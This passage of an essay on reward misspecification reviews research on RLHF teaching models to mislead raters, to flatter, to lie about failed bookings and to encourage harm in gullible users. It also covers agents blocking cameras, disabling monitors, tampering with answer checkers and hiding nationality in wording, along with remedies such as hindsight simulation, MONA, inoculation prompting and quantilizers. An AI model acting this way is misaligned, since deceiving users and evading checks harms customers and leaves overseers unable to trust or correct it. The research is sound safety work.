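Designers can close a loophole in a scoring program by rewriting the program, but they don't have that option when people rate a chatbot. The shop's customers rate each chat before the laptop arrives, so their ratings are partly predictions, and much of what they know about the laptop comes from the assistant they are rating. The shop could instead wait until customers have used the laptop, and train the assistant on what they think then.

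Liang and colleagues define two values that separate these kinds of feedback. The foresight value of a reply is the benefit the customer expects, given what she believes after reading it. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts, using estimates that don't depend on the reply. In an invented example, a laptop that suits the customer is worth 1 and one that doesn't is worth −1:

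| Reply | Laptop she buys | Chance she thinks it has of suiting her | Real chance | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | The cheap one | 95% | 30% | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Candid | The dearer one | 80% | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training on foresight value favours the flattering reply only because that reply raises her expectations, which is easier than finding her a better laptop. Training on hindsight value favours the candid reply instead.

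### Raters who approve of wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at convincing people without making it more accurate. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers to judge answers about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge computer programs. The raters had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers already knew which answers were right from readers who had worked without a time limit, and which programs were right from a full set of software tests.

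| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on verdicts about similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% and 47.9% |

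Correctness barely improved in any of the three. Each passage question had two possible answers, so a rater who guessed would be wrong half the time. Raters were wrong 42.9% of the time before the model was trained with the first reward model, and 58.5% of the time afterwards.

The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often when arguing for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the raters wrote. The raters spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's, so they hadn't become careless. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the model's wrong outputs misled people far less often, so the problem was mainly the feedback.

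These were small models with 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time might have caught more errors, because they had the passage or program in front of them. But the shop's customer can't solve her problem by reading the chat more carefully, because she hasn't yet used the laptop for a month.

### Telling each user what earns a thumbs-up

Companies can also train on ratings from users, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) studied this with simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when told about an error, and the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded or to suggest the trip might not be a good idea.

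In another setting, users discussed problems such as drug use with the assistant. Only 2% of users would reward it for encouraging the harmful behaviour, and the background descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the assistant. The model learned to encourage the behaviour in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice, which raised its score with the 2% without lowering it with the others. This also made the problem hard to detect, because the model did no worse on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity than it had before training.

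The researchers tried two remedies. Adding safety data to the training mix did little in the drug-use setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with a second model worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about the ticket and instead talked users out of the trip. The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, so it shows that such feedback can teach targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in deployed products.

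Real users encountered a related failure in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company initially concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

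Before release, the model had done well on the usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it based on the users' response. The company later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let such problems block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier statement, quoted by Willison (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

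OpenAI's account can't show how much the new reward contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier research, saying that most of the evidence was observational and often left unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation method or both together made models more sycophantic. The paper proposes that people's comparisons produce a biased reward model, which then produces a more strongly biased policy.

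Under the formulas for RLHF, a small bias can grow in this way. Suppose raters pick the more agreeable of two equally good replies 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeable reply then scores 0.2 points higher. If the KL penalty has a weight (β) of 0.1 and the policy starts out equally likely to give either reply, the optimal policy gives the agreeable one 88% of the time.

The problem may extend beyond agreeing with people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF made models significantly more prone to indifference to the truth, which includes empty rhetoric, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

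### Showing the rater what happened next

Liang and colleagues propose to fix the feedback by simulating the consequences of a reply before anyone rates it. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). In their main experiment, it works like this:

1. A simulated customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a TV with 8K resolution. She talks to the assistants of two shops, which can see product details that she can't.
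2. She decides what to buy from each shop, if anything.
3. A world model, which is a language model that predicts consequences, works out whether each purchase meets her requirement. It doesn't see the conversation.
4. A simulated rater considers both conversations and their results, and chooses the shop with the better service.
5. Training uses these choices in the same way as ordinary RLHF.

The third step removes the reward for raising false hopes. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told a customer that the cheapest TV had 8K resolution, although the product data didn't specify its resolution. She believed this and bought the TV, so at that point she had good reason to be pleased with the service. In the simulation, she would buy the same TV and then learn that it didn't meet her requirement. The assistant can still influence which TV she buys, but not whether that TV meets her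 requirement.

Liang and colleagues point out that hindsight simulation removes the assistant's incentive to distort the forecast even if the world model makes mistakes, because the assistant's replies can't make those mistakes any larger. But the forecast is still a proxy for people's actual later judgements, and the assistant may benefit from its errors. If the world model wrongly predicts that cheap laptops edit video well, an assistant that recommends them will score highly without having distorted the forecast.

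### How far ahead the simulation has to look

A simulation that stops too early could miss the harm. Liang and colleagues prove that a longer one brings the rater's choice closer to the choice she would make if she could see the whole future. Suppose she compares two courses of events after seeing N steps of their consequences. Let D be the true difference in their total reward, and let each step count γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. If she chooses with the kind of randomness that the Bradley–Terry model describes, the probability that she picks the first lies between

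σ(c(D − w)) and σ(c(D + w)), where w = γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x), c measures how reliably she picks the better option, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. The margin w bounds how much the unseen future could matter. Ordinary RLHF corresponds to N = 0.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.9, w is 9 when N is 0, about 2.5 when N is 12 and about 0.06 when N is 48. Getting w below 0.1 takes 43 simulated steps when γ is 0.9 but 687 when γ is 0.99. A designer can make short simulations look adequate by choosing a low γ, but that means deciding that late harms hardly count.

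The theorem also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same and that she judges each course of events by its total reward. It therefore doesn't address the doubts about whether approval in hindsight is a sound standard.

### What buyers thought after learning the facts

The researchers first tested the method with simulated customers. They scored each decision 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product that didn't meet her requirement. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price she paid. Paying $1,860 for an 8K TV when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,438 would score 0.77.

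On a scale from −1 to 1, a Llama-2 model trained on immediate feedback received an average satisfaction rating of 0.97, but its customers' true utility was −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 and raised the utility to 0.18. The utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model served as the world model, although it was much less accurate.

They then recruited 200 people, each of whom shopped with an assistant trained by one of the two methods. Participants received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

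| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

If the shop had compared the two assistants in a trial and collected ratings at the end of each chat, it would have seen almost no difference between them (first row), although one caused nearly three times as much regret. OpenAI relied on this sort of evidence when it released the GPT-4o update.

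The study is good evidence that hindsight training can make an assistant more honest about product features. It is weaker evidence about approval in hindsight more generally, for three reasons:

- The raters in training were language models. Liang and colleagues compared them with people in ten scenarios, and the model's preferred shop matched the majority's choice every time, but ten similar shopping problems are a small sample.
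- Participants made a single decision in a session that lasted about five minutes. The later rating came moments after the first, not after a month of use.
- The requirement was fixed before the conversation began. Checking whether a TV has 8K resolution is much easier than finding out whether someone is glad she wanted an 8K TV.

Liang and colleagues also report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant told her that only a $950 model had them, though a $770 model did too, and she bought the more expensive one. The simulation would show that her dishwasher had the right racks, but nothing about the cheaper model, which she had never heard of. They also trained some assistants with full hindsight, which includes the facts about every product, but real buyers rarely get that information.

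### Why an agent might do better without outcomes

Rewarding a system for outcomes can be dangerous when it takes many steps, because early steps may change how the outcome is measured. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, proposes that a system should learn from an overseer's foresight instead.

In one example, an agent pushes boxes on a small grid. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. A camera monitors the hole, and the task ends as soon as the camera detects a box going in. The designer wants the agent to deliver one box, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both. Delivering one box in 10 moves would earn 0.90 points, while blocking the camera and delivering both in 30 moves would earn 1.70.

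Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward for the present step and the other terms are later rewards. Blocking the camera costs a few moves now but brings an extra point later, so training reinforces it. MONA instead chooses each action to maximise

r₁ + A

where A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The later rewards have disappeared from the formula. Blocking the camera now pays only if the overseer thinks that it will help to get a box into the hole. She doesn't have to recognise it as a trick. It is enough that she sees no good reason for it.

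Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the states and rewards that come after its current step. The agent can still benefit from making the current step look good to the overseer, so the method can't prevent flattery, which takes only one step.

The MONA paper also tested the method on language models, using the same feedback for MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. In one task, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Under MONA, it earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

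In the other task, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The model trained in the ordinary way never mentioned nationality, but it described the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one and used the tone to decide. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without using nationality.

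Farquhar and colleagues' main evidence against hindsight feedback comes from a variation on the loan task. They rewarded each rewritten application based on the decision a second, fixed model made after reading it. The first model could no longer coordinate with its own later steps, but it still learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its text, and the second model picked it up. Judging a step by its simulated result had brought the exploit back, even though training still optimized only one step at a time. They conclude that foresight feedback, combined with other methods to deal with flattery, will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities.

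### A chat assistant and a website agent

Of the shop's two systems, the chat assistant is the one suited to hindsight ratings, because it gives advice and then plays no further part. It can't make a slow laptop faster or edit the customer's records, and a month later she can report whether the laptop works. It could cheat mainly by misleading her before she rates it, but it could also mislead an overseer who relied on its own account.

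The agent that runs the website could disable a monitor on Monday, make a risky change on Tuesday and report on Friday that the week went perfectly. An outcome-based reward would reinforce the whole sequence. Under MONA, an engineer would judge each change by whether it seemed useful to her, so disabling the monitor would get no reward unless she saw a reason for it.

This works only if she can understand each step. A step with thousands of lines of code could contain a complete exploit. She would also block some good ideas that she couldn't follow. Farquhar and colleagues think AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. They accept this limitation only where a hidden failure would be very serious, and in January 2025 they advised developers to improve their monitoring of existing systems before resorting to MONA.

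The disagreement is narrower than the words "hindsight" and "foresight" suggest, because a simulated outcome is also a forecast. Liang and colleagues replace the customer's forecast with one from a world model that isn't given the sales pitch, while Farquhar and colleagues rely on an overseer who hasn't seen the result. The choice between them depends on whether the system can more easily mislead the person who judges its steps or manipulate the process that produces its results. The loan experiment suggests that a language model can sometimes manipulate that process through its wording alone, so even the chat assistant isn't entirely safe to train on simulated outcomes.

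### Late verdicts and missing ones

Real hindsight avoids the errors of simulated hindsight, but it is slow. If the shop updates its assistant every day, a verdict that arrives after a month concerns a version 30 updates old. The customer may have exchanged twenty messages with that version, and the shop can't tell from her verdict which of them led her to the wrong laptop. The customers who reply may also be unusually pleased or angry.

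*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses a judgement that comes much sooner, in the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, gets a paragraph, and complains. The method shows the model the original prompt together with the complaint and recalculates the probability of each word in the first reply. Words that become less likely were probably part of the mistake, so the model learns to avoid them even without seeing a complaint.

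This works for mistakes that a user notices during the conversation, but a customer who has just read the flattering reply would more likely write back to say thank you.

Some harms stay hidden from the person who gives the verdict. If a laptop secretly copies its owner's files, waiting longer won't help, and the shop would have to inspect the laptops itself. Suppose it inspects one in a hundred, and the assistant gains 1 point whenever it recommends a harmful laptop that escapes inspection. The penalty for getting caught must then exceed 99 points for such recommendations to lower the assistant's average score. The inspectors also have to know what to look for. An overseer who approves individual steps can catch a harm that would never surface, provided that the system takes a visible step towards it that has no good explanation.

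### Influencing the person who judges later

An assistant that can't gain by raising the customer's hopes may still gain by changing how she judges the result. It could tell her that every laptop struggles with long videos, so that when hers does, she blames the task and not the laptop. Carroll and colleagues found the same incentive in the case of Bob, who was converted by conspiracy theories and later approved of them.

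The theory behind hindsight simulation assumes that the customer's preferences are fixed, which rules out this possibility. The method doesn't fully rule it out, because the rater sees the conversation as well as the outcome, and a persuasive conversation could influence how she judges both.

Williams and colleagues built a setting in which later feedback rewarded harm directly. Simulated users asked whether they should try something risky, such as smoking, and rated the assistant again after they had decided. Those who went ahead had a good experience at first, which could raise their later ratings. The assistant learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users took the risk. The researchers call this setting unrealistic, but it illustrates what can happen when users give their later ratings after enjoying a risky choice but before it harms them.

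The shop could ask someone who had never spoken to the assistant to make the later judgement. That person would be much harder for the assistant to influence, but she would have to guess what the customer cares about, and the training signal would no longer be the customer's own approval.

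## Is the difficulty overstated?

The outsider who judges the customer's purchase could be a language model. It has learned from a vast amount of writing what people hope for when they buy a laptop, and it can judge a million purchases a day. If it judges about as well as a sensible person, designers may already have the function they thought nobody could write. A second objection is that they never needed such a function, because a loss function is only a tool for shaping a system and doesn't have to express anyone's values.

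### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, addressed the first objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded. He separates three things:

- Understanding means that a system can predict what people value. It might still lie about this or stay silent.
- Value identification means that people have an explicit function they can consult about the value of any outcome.
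- Motivation means that a system acts to maximise that function.

Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers never thought the problem was getting an AI to understand human values. But he argues that they expected both value identification and motivation to be difficult, and that GPT-4 made value identification look easier.

As evidence of what they expected, Barnett quotes Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time. In 2016 Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. Barnett also rereads a MIRI essay titled "The genie knows, but doesn't care". The genie in that essay cares only about the function its programmer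 gave it and ignores what the programmer meant, so the fault is in the specification.

GPT-4 usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it generally did what users intended rather than what they literally said. It also gave its verdicts in plain text that people could read and use. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a more capable model whether an outcome was good or bad, and use the answer as an adequate "human value function", meaning one about as good as a human's judgement. He thinks Yudkowsky's story of the burning building requires nothing better, because the function would only need to match the judgements of the man in the wheelchair.

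Barnett suspects that MIRI's researchers expected machines to understand language only shortly before they reached human-level general intelligence, which would be too late to help. In 2010 a commenter wrote that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." Rob Bensinger of MIRI has since acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect models as good at language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 to arrive so early.

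### What MIRI's researchers replied

Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, a point he repeated in his 2024 note on the Outcome Pump. In his view, the difficulty is that a safe system's preferences, not just its picture of the world, must contain all the information in human wishes. Methods for putting anything into a system's preferences are already unreliable, and they become more dangerous the more a designer has to put in.

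Barnett's supporters can reply that the designer doesn't have to specify much, since a short program could query GPT about what is good. Another participant in the discussion objected that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a language model, unlike a stranger on the telephone, can supply the millions of verdicts that training can require. But the comparison also exposes a weakness in the plan. If a system read the stranger one proposal after another until he approved one, his approval would be better evidence that he had blind spots than that the proposal was good.

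Soares similarly argued that the hard part of specifying values is finding concepts that are "robustly worth optimizing for", and that answering ethical dilemmas as well as a person does isn't enough. Barnett asked whether ordinary people could find such concepts. Soares replied that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by pointing to whatever they would conclude after more thought. But he wouldn't point a superintelligence at a language model's representation of what people would conclude, because small flaws in that representation could cause large differences in the result.

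Barnett also asked for an example of something that people could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He doubted that it would propose anything like coherent extrapolated volition, though he called this only a tangential test. He also thinks choosing what to optimise is less than a fifth of the alignment problem, so most of his concerns would remain even if Barnett were entirely right on this point.

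### Judging a case and surviving a search

Barnett describes the function he has in mind both as one whose judgements fairly accurately reflect those of ordinary people and as one that "can be optimized safely". Conversations with GPT-4 are good evidence of the first but weak evidence of the second, because an ordinary user isn't searching for the cases that GPT-4 gets wrong.

Suppose a model that scores replies overrates one in a thousand, and each overrated reply scores above all the accurately rated ones. A designer who checks 50 replies has a 95% chance of finding no overrated replies. A system that generates 1,000 replies and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of keeping an overrated reply, and with 10,000 replies the chance is above 99.99%.

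Developers now write down values and rely on language models to apply them. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons behind its principles. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that covers, among other things, whose instructions come first when they conflict. Neither document is a loss function, so to train on one directly, a developer needs a way to turn it into a score, for example by having a language model read the principles and choose the better of two replies. Rubrics are narrower, since each covers a single prompt.

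Written principles fill many of the gaps that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found in reward functions. A constitution can include the principle that a robot should avoid needless damage, without mentioning vases, and a capable judge will recognise that breaking a vase counts. But the robot can learn during training to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The rubric experiments come close to testing this. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge judged ordinary answers well but gave more and more undeserved credit as training went on. A stronger judge gave much less, as Barnett would expect. Even so, checkers who didn't see the rubric preferred the answers from before training, so applying the criteria well can't make up for missing criteria.

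Criteria can also reward the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) argues that reward functions often mix people's goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them, whether people write the functions or a system learns them. A medical rubric might award points for advising the patient to see a specialist, because that often helps. A model that maximised the points would give every patient that advice. A judge with ordinary human opinions might not catch this, because people also tend to approve of things that usually lead to good results.

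Barnett is right that designers no longer need anything like a verdict on every possible rescue. A few pages of principles and a capable judge cover far more cases than a list of patches, and they may be good enough for a system that doesn't search very hard. But Barnett should concede that human-level judgement isn't enough for a function that "can be optimized safely". Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback derived from human judgements, and people then approved more of the models' wrong answers than they had before the training.

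### A loss as a chisel

Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, concludes that designers don't need a safe objective, although he is even more pessimistic about finding one. He is 95% confident that objectives for real-world tasks will give some inputs high scores for reasons unrelated to the designer's aim. He points out that nobody has found a safe objective even for duplicating a strawberry and then doing nothing.

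Turner rejects a three-step plan in which the designer writes an objective that is safe for a smart agent to maximise, uses it as the loss function, and then gets the agent to care about nothing else. He thinks the first and third steps are extremely hard and unnecessary, and that the second needlessly assumes that a good training signal must also be a good description of the goal.

His argument starts from what a loss does during training. After each of the shop assistant's replies, the rating determines how the program adjusts the network. The assistant doesn't need to receive the rating. A programmer could delete the reward function after each adjustment and restore it before the next, and training would produce the same assistant.

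Turner compares a loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it carves. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws. The trainer doesn't care about lifted paws for their own sake, so the treats are a poor description of what she wants, but they can still help to produce it.

He also distinguishes an agent that cares about diamonds from one that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds its plans will produce. The second agent gains by finding a plan that fools the grader, so its designer has to make the grader impossible to fool. The first agent has no reason to fool a grader, because doing so wouldn't produce diamonds.

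Turner uses people as evidence that training can produce the first kind of agent. He argues that rewards in the brain shape what people value without becoming their main goal. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising his future reward. Turner contrasts him with a woman described in a 1986 medical report, who had an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She discovered that it also gave her erotic pleasure and spent whole days stimulating herself, neglecting her family and her health. Turner thinks it is fortunate that most people don't maximise the brain's reward, because her case shows how badly things can go when someone does.

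If he is right, designers should worry most about the reward in early and middle training, when a system's values are forming. Once a system is superintelligent, it could stop its own learning if it didn't want to change, so its score for designing a strange new factory would hardly matter.

Turner also warns that penalising bad behaviour can teach the wrong lesson. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and a test leads it to believe that someone outside the laboratory is dying and that there is no time to ask permission to leave. The AI leaves to help, and the training program penalises it for leaving without permission. The penalty enforces a sensible rule, but it could make the AI less inclined to save people.

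### Some systems do pursue the score

The chisel comparison doesn't fit every algorithm. Turner's original argument that reward isn't what a trained agent optimises was about methods that adjust a policy directly, as in the shop. Some other agents plan by predicting the reward from each course of action and choosing the highest, so predicted reward is their target by design. *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the discussion site LessWrong, reports that the writer gwern made this objection for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Best-of-n sampling is a simple example of choosing by score. It doesn't change the network, so any error in the score directly affects which reply the user gets.

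Even where the comparison to a chisel fits, a flawed reward still trains bad behavior. The shop's assistant learns to flatter because flattering replies earn high ratings, whether or not high ratings are its goal. Turner has since said that his argument was about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake, not about unintended solutions like this one, which he agrees are common.

Even if a loss needn't describe the designer's values, it must still reward the right behaviour in the situations that training covers. Commenting on a draft of Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested a standard between this and perfection. In the situations a system can reach, the reward should track real value well enough that the system can't predict where the two differ. This is much less demanding than being right about every possible outcome, but it is still hard to meet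 when a system can reach as many situations as the shop's website agent can.

Turner discussed a simpler case with Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms outer and inner alignment. A researcher watches a robot through one-way glass and presses a reward button whenever it reaches a gold coin at the end of a maze. The robot could fool her by replacing the window with a convincing video display. Turner thinks this flaw in the reward is harmless if the robot learns to care about gold coins and never wants to fool anyone. In a dialogue that Turner wrote and Hubinger accepted as a fair account of his view, Hubinger agrees in principle but expects that in practice the researcher would need more reward data to rule out silver coins as a goal, and perhaps to discourage deception.

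Current models also pursue goals very close to the score. The results from Zhong and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 and o3 had learned to treat passing tests as the goal. An agent with that goal has a reason to exploit faulty tests, even if it doesn't want reward itself.

Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen any tendency they have to seek it. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a system that reliably prefers reward to completing its task. In one Anthropic experiment he cites, Claude almost never modified its own reward function, even after training that nudged it towards doing so.

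The case of the woman with the electrode also gives his critics some support. She presumably cared about her family before she had the electrode, but she neglected them once she could produce the reward directly. A system whose values formed properly in early training might be vulnerable in the same way.

### One exploit, different characters

If a loss only shapes a system, rewarding the same behaviour in different training contexts might produce systems with different characters. Researchers have found evidence for this in models that learn to exploit their tasks.

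Training a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as reckless advice about extreme sports, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025 Anthropic studied the same effect in models that had learned to exploit their rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced it in a simple open-source environment. Models that learned to exploit the reward became more misaligned on separate tests.

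*Shallow Beliefs* also reproduced a surprising remedy called inoculation prompting, which is to ask for the bad behaviour during training. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used it when fine-tuning models on examples of code that cheats. They added an instruction to the training prompts that the code should work only on the test case provided and fail on all other inputs, then left the instruction out when they used the model. They hypothesised that the model would learn to cheat only when asked.

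A calculation suggests why this might work. Suppose a model can answer honestly or cheat, and it cheats with probability p. Training on an example of cheating pushes the model towards cheating in proportion to 1 − p. If the model cheats 1% of the time without an instruction, 1 − p is 0.99. If it cheats 90% of the time when the prompt asks for it, 1 − p is only 0.1, so the example changes the model much less. This explanation fits Wichers and colleagues' recommendation to choose the instruction that best elicits the behaviour before training.

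The prompt can greatly change what a model does by default. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models solved arithmetic puzzles but could also tamper with the file that checked their answers. They exploited this loophole nearly 100% of the time when the training prompt contained an instruction pointing to it, and almost never once the researchers removed the instruction.

Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, measured how often models cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into the code. They fine-tuned three models on examples of such cheating, with and without inoculation:

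| | Cheating after training without inoculation | Cheating after inoculation | Cheating after inoculation, when a user asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% |

This version of the method also adds clean examples to the training data, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. Training also didn't create all the cheating in the last column, since Gemma cheated 96.9% of the time when asked to before any fine-tuning.

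Inoculation doesn't remove what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, trained models on insecure code with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and telling them that they wrote secure code also brought it back to some degree.

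Africa and Holmes tried to make the behaviour harder to trigger by replacing the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type, and removing the word before deployment. When a user typed the English instruction into models that had learned bad advice, between 12% and 32% of answers were misaligned after ordinary inoculation, compared with at most 8% after the new method. But the new method only hides the behaviour. An automated search for unusual prompts, with access to the models' weights, still recovered much of it in two of the three models.

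The results were weaker for sycophancy, the fault in the shop's assistant. After training on sycophantic answers to maths problems, Qwen agreed with a user's wrong answer 29.8% of the time without inoculation and 17.7% with it. For OLMo, the figures were 14.9% and 14.7%. The invented word did worse than the English instruction on both models.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk training for Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Africa and Holmes cite other work in which the technique gave only partial protection against exploits in reinforcement learning. *Shallow Beliefs* tested another form of the same idea by training a model on invented documents meant to give it beliefs that would prevent misalignment from spreading. Tests suggested that the model had adopted the beliefs, but learning to exploit the reward still made it more misaligned.

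These experiments are good evidence for Turner's view that the score alone doesn't determine what a system becomes. Two systems can learn the same exploit and still behave very differently when nobody asks for the exploit, and people who want the loss to capture our values should concede this. But the invented documents failed, so Turner should accept that designers can't yet predict these effects well enough to rely on them. A developer who wants to permit an exploit during training also has to anticipate roughly what it will be. In *Shallow Beliefs*, training in environments that were harder to exploit reduced misalignment too, so it still helps to get the objective right.

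## Can weaker optimisation or revisable objectives make an imperfect loss safe?

Some researchers accept that the objective will be wrong and try to limit the damage, either by optimising it less strongly or by leaving it open to revision. The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop training early, but the designer has to know roughly where true performance peaks. Goldilocks' law guarantees that some mild optimisation helps, but it doesn't specify how much optimisation to use.

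### Choosing at random from the best 1%

In 2015 Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed a restraint that comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution. This gives the probability of each action under some fairly safe source of behaviour, such as a person doing the same job. The quantilizer then chooses an action in three steps:

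1. It ranks the possible actions by proxy score.
2. It keeps the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

If q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the person. As q approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the highest-scoring action the person might ever take.

Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution makes each remaining action 1/q times as likely, so Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q. Now let h(a) be the harm that a does and the proxy ignores, and suppose that h(a) is never negative. Then

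Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) h(a)

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is.

Suppose the shop's website agent learns its base distribution from the shop's engineers. An engineer disables the monitor in one change out of 100,000, which does $1 million of damage, and all other changes are harmless. The engineers' expected harm is $10 per change. Disabling the monitor gets the highest proxy score, so a maximiser does it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does it once in 1,000 changes, so its expected harm is $1,000 per change.

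If the proxy scores of the engineers' changes are roughly normal, other values of q give these results:

| q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the engineers' | Expected harm per change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $20 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | $100 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | $1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | $100,000 |

The harm grows much faster than the score. A q of 0.01 also loses most of the benefit of rare good ideas. If an engineer would think of a brilliant repair once in 100,000 changes, the quantilizer makes it at most once in 1,000, because the limit applies equally to brilliant and terrible actions. The guarantee also depends on how safe the base distribution is, and $1,000 per change may still be too much for a shop that makes 1,000 changes a year.

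Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the n samples, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its base probability. The expected harm from choosing the best of 100 samples is therefore at most 100 times that of a single sample. A KL penalty sets no such limit on how much more likely an individual action can become, which is why it can fail when errors are heavy-tailed.

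The bound weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Picking from the top half at each of ten steps can make a harmful sequence 1,024 (2^10) times more likely. To keep the original bound, the agent has to rank complete plans, which is much harder.

### When the guarantee fails

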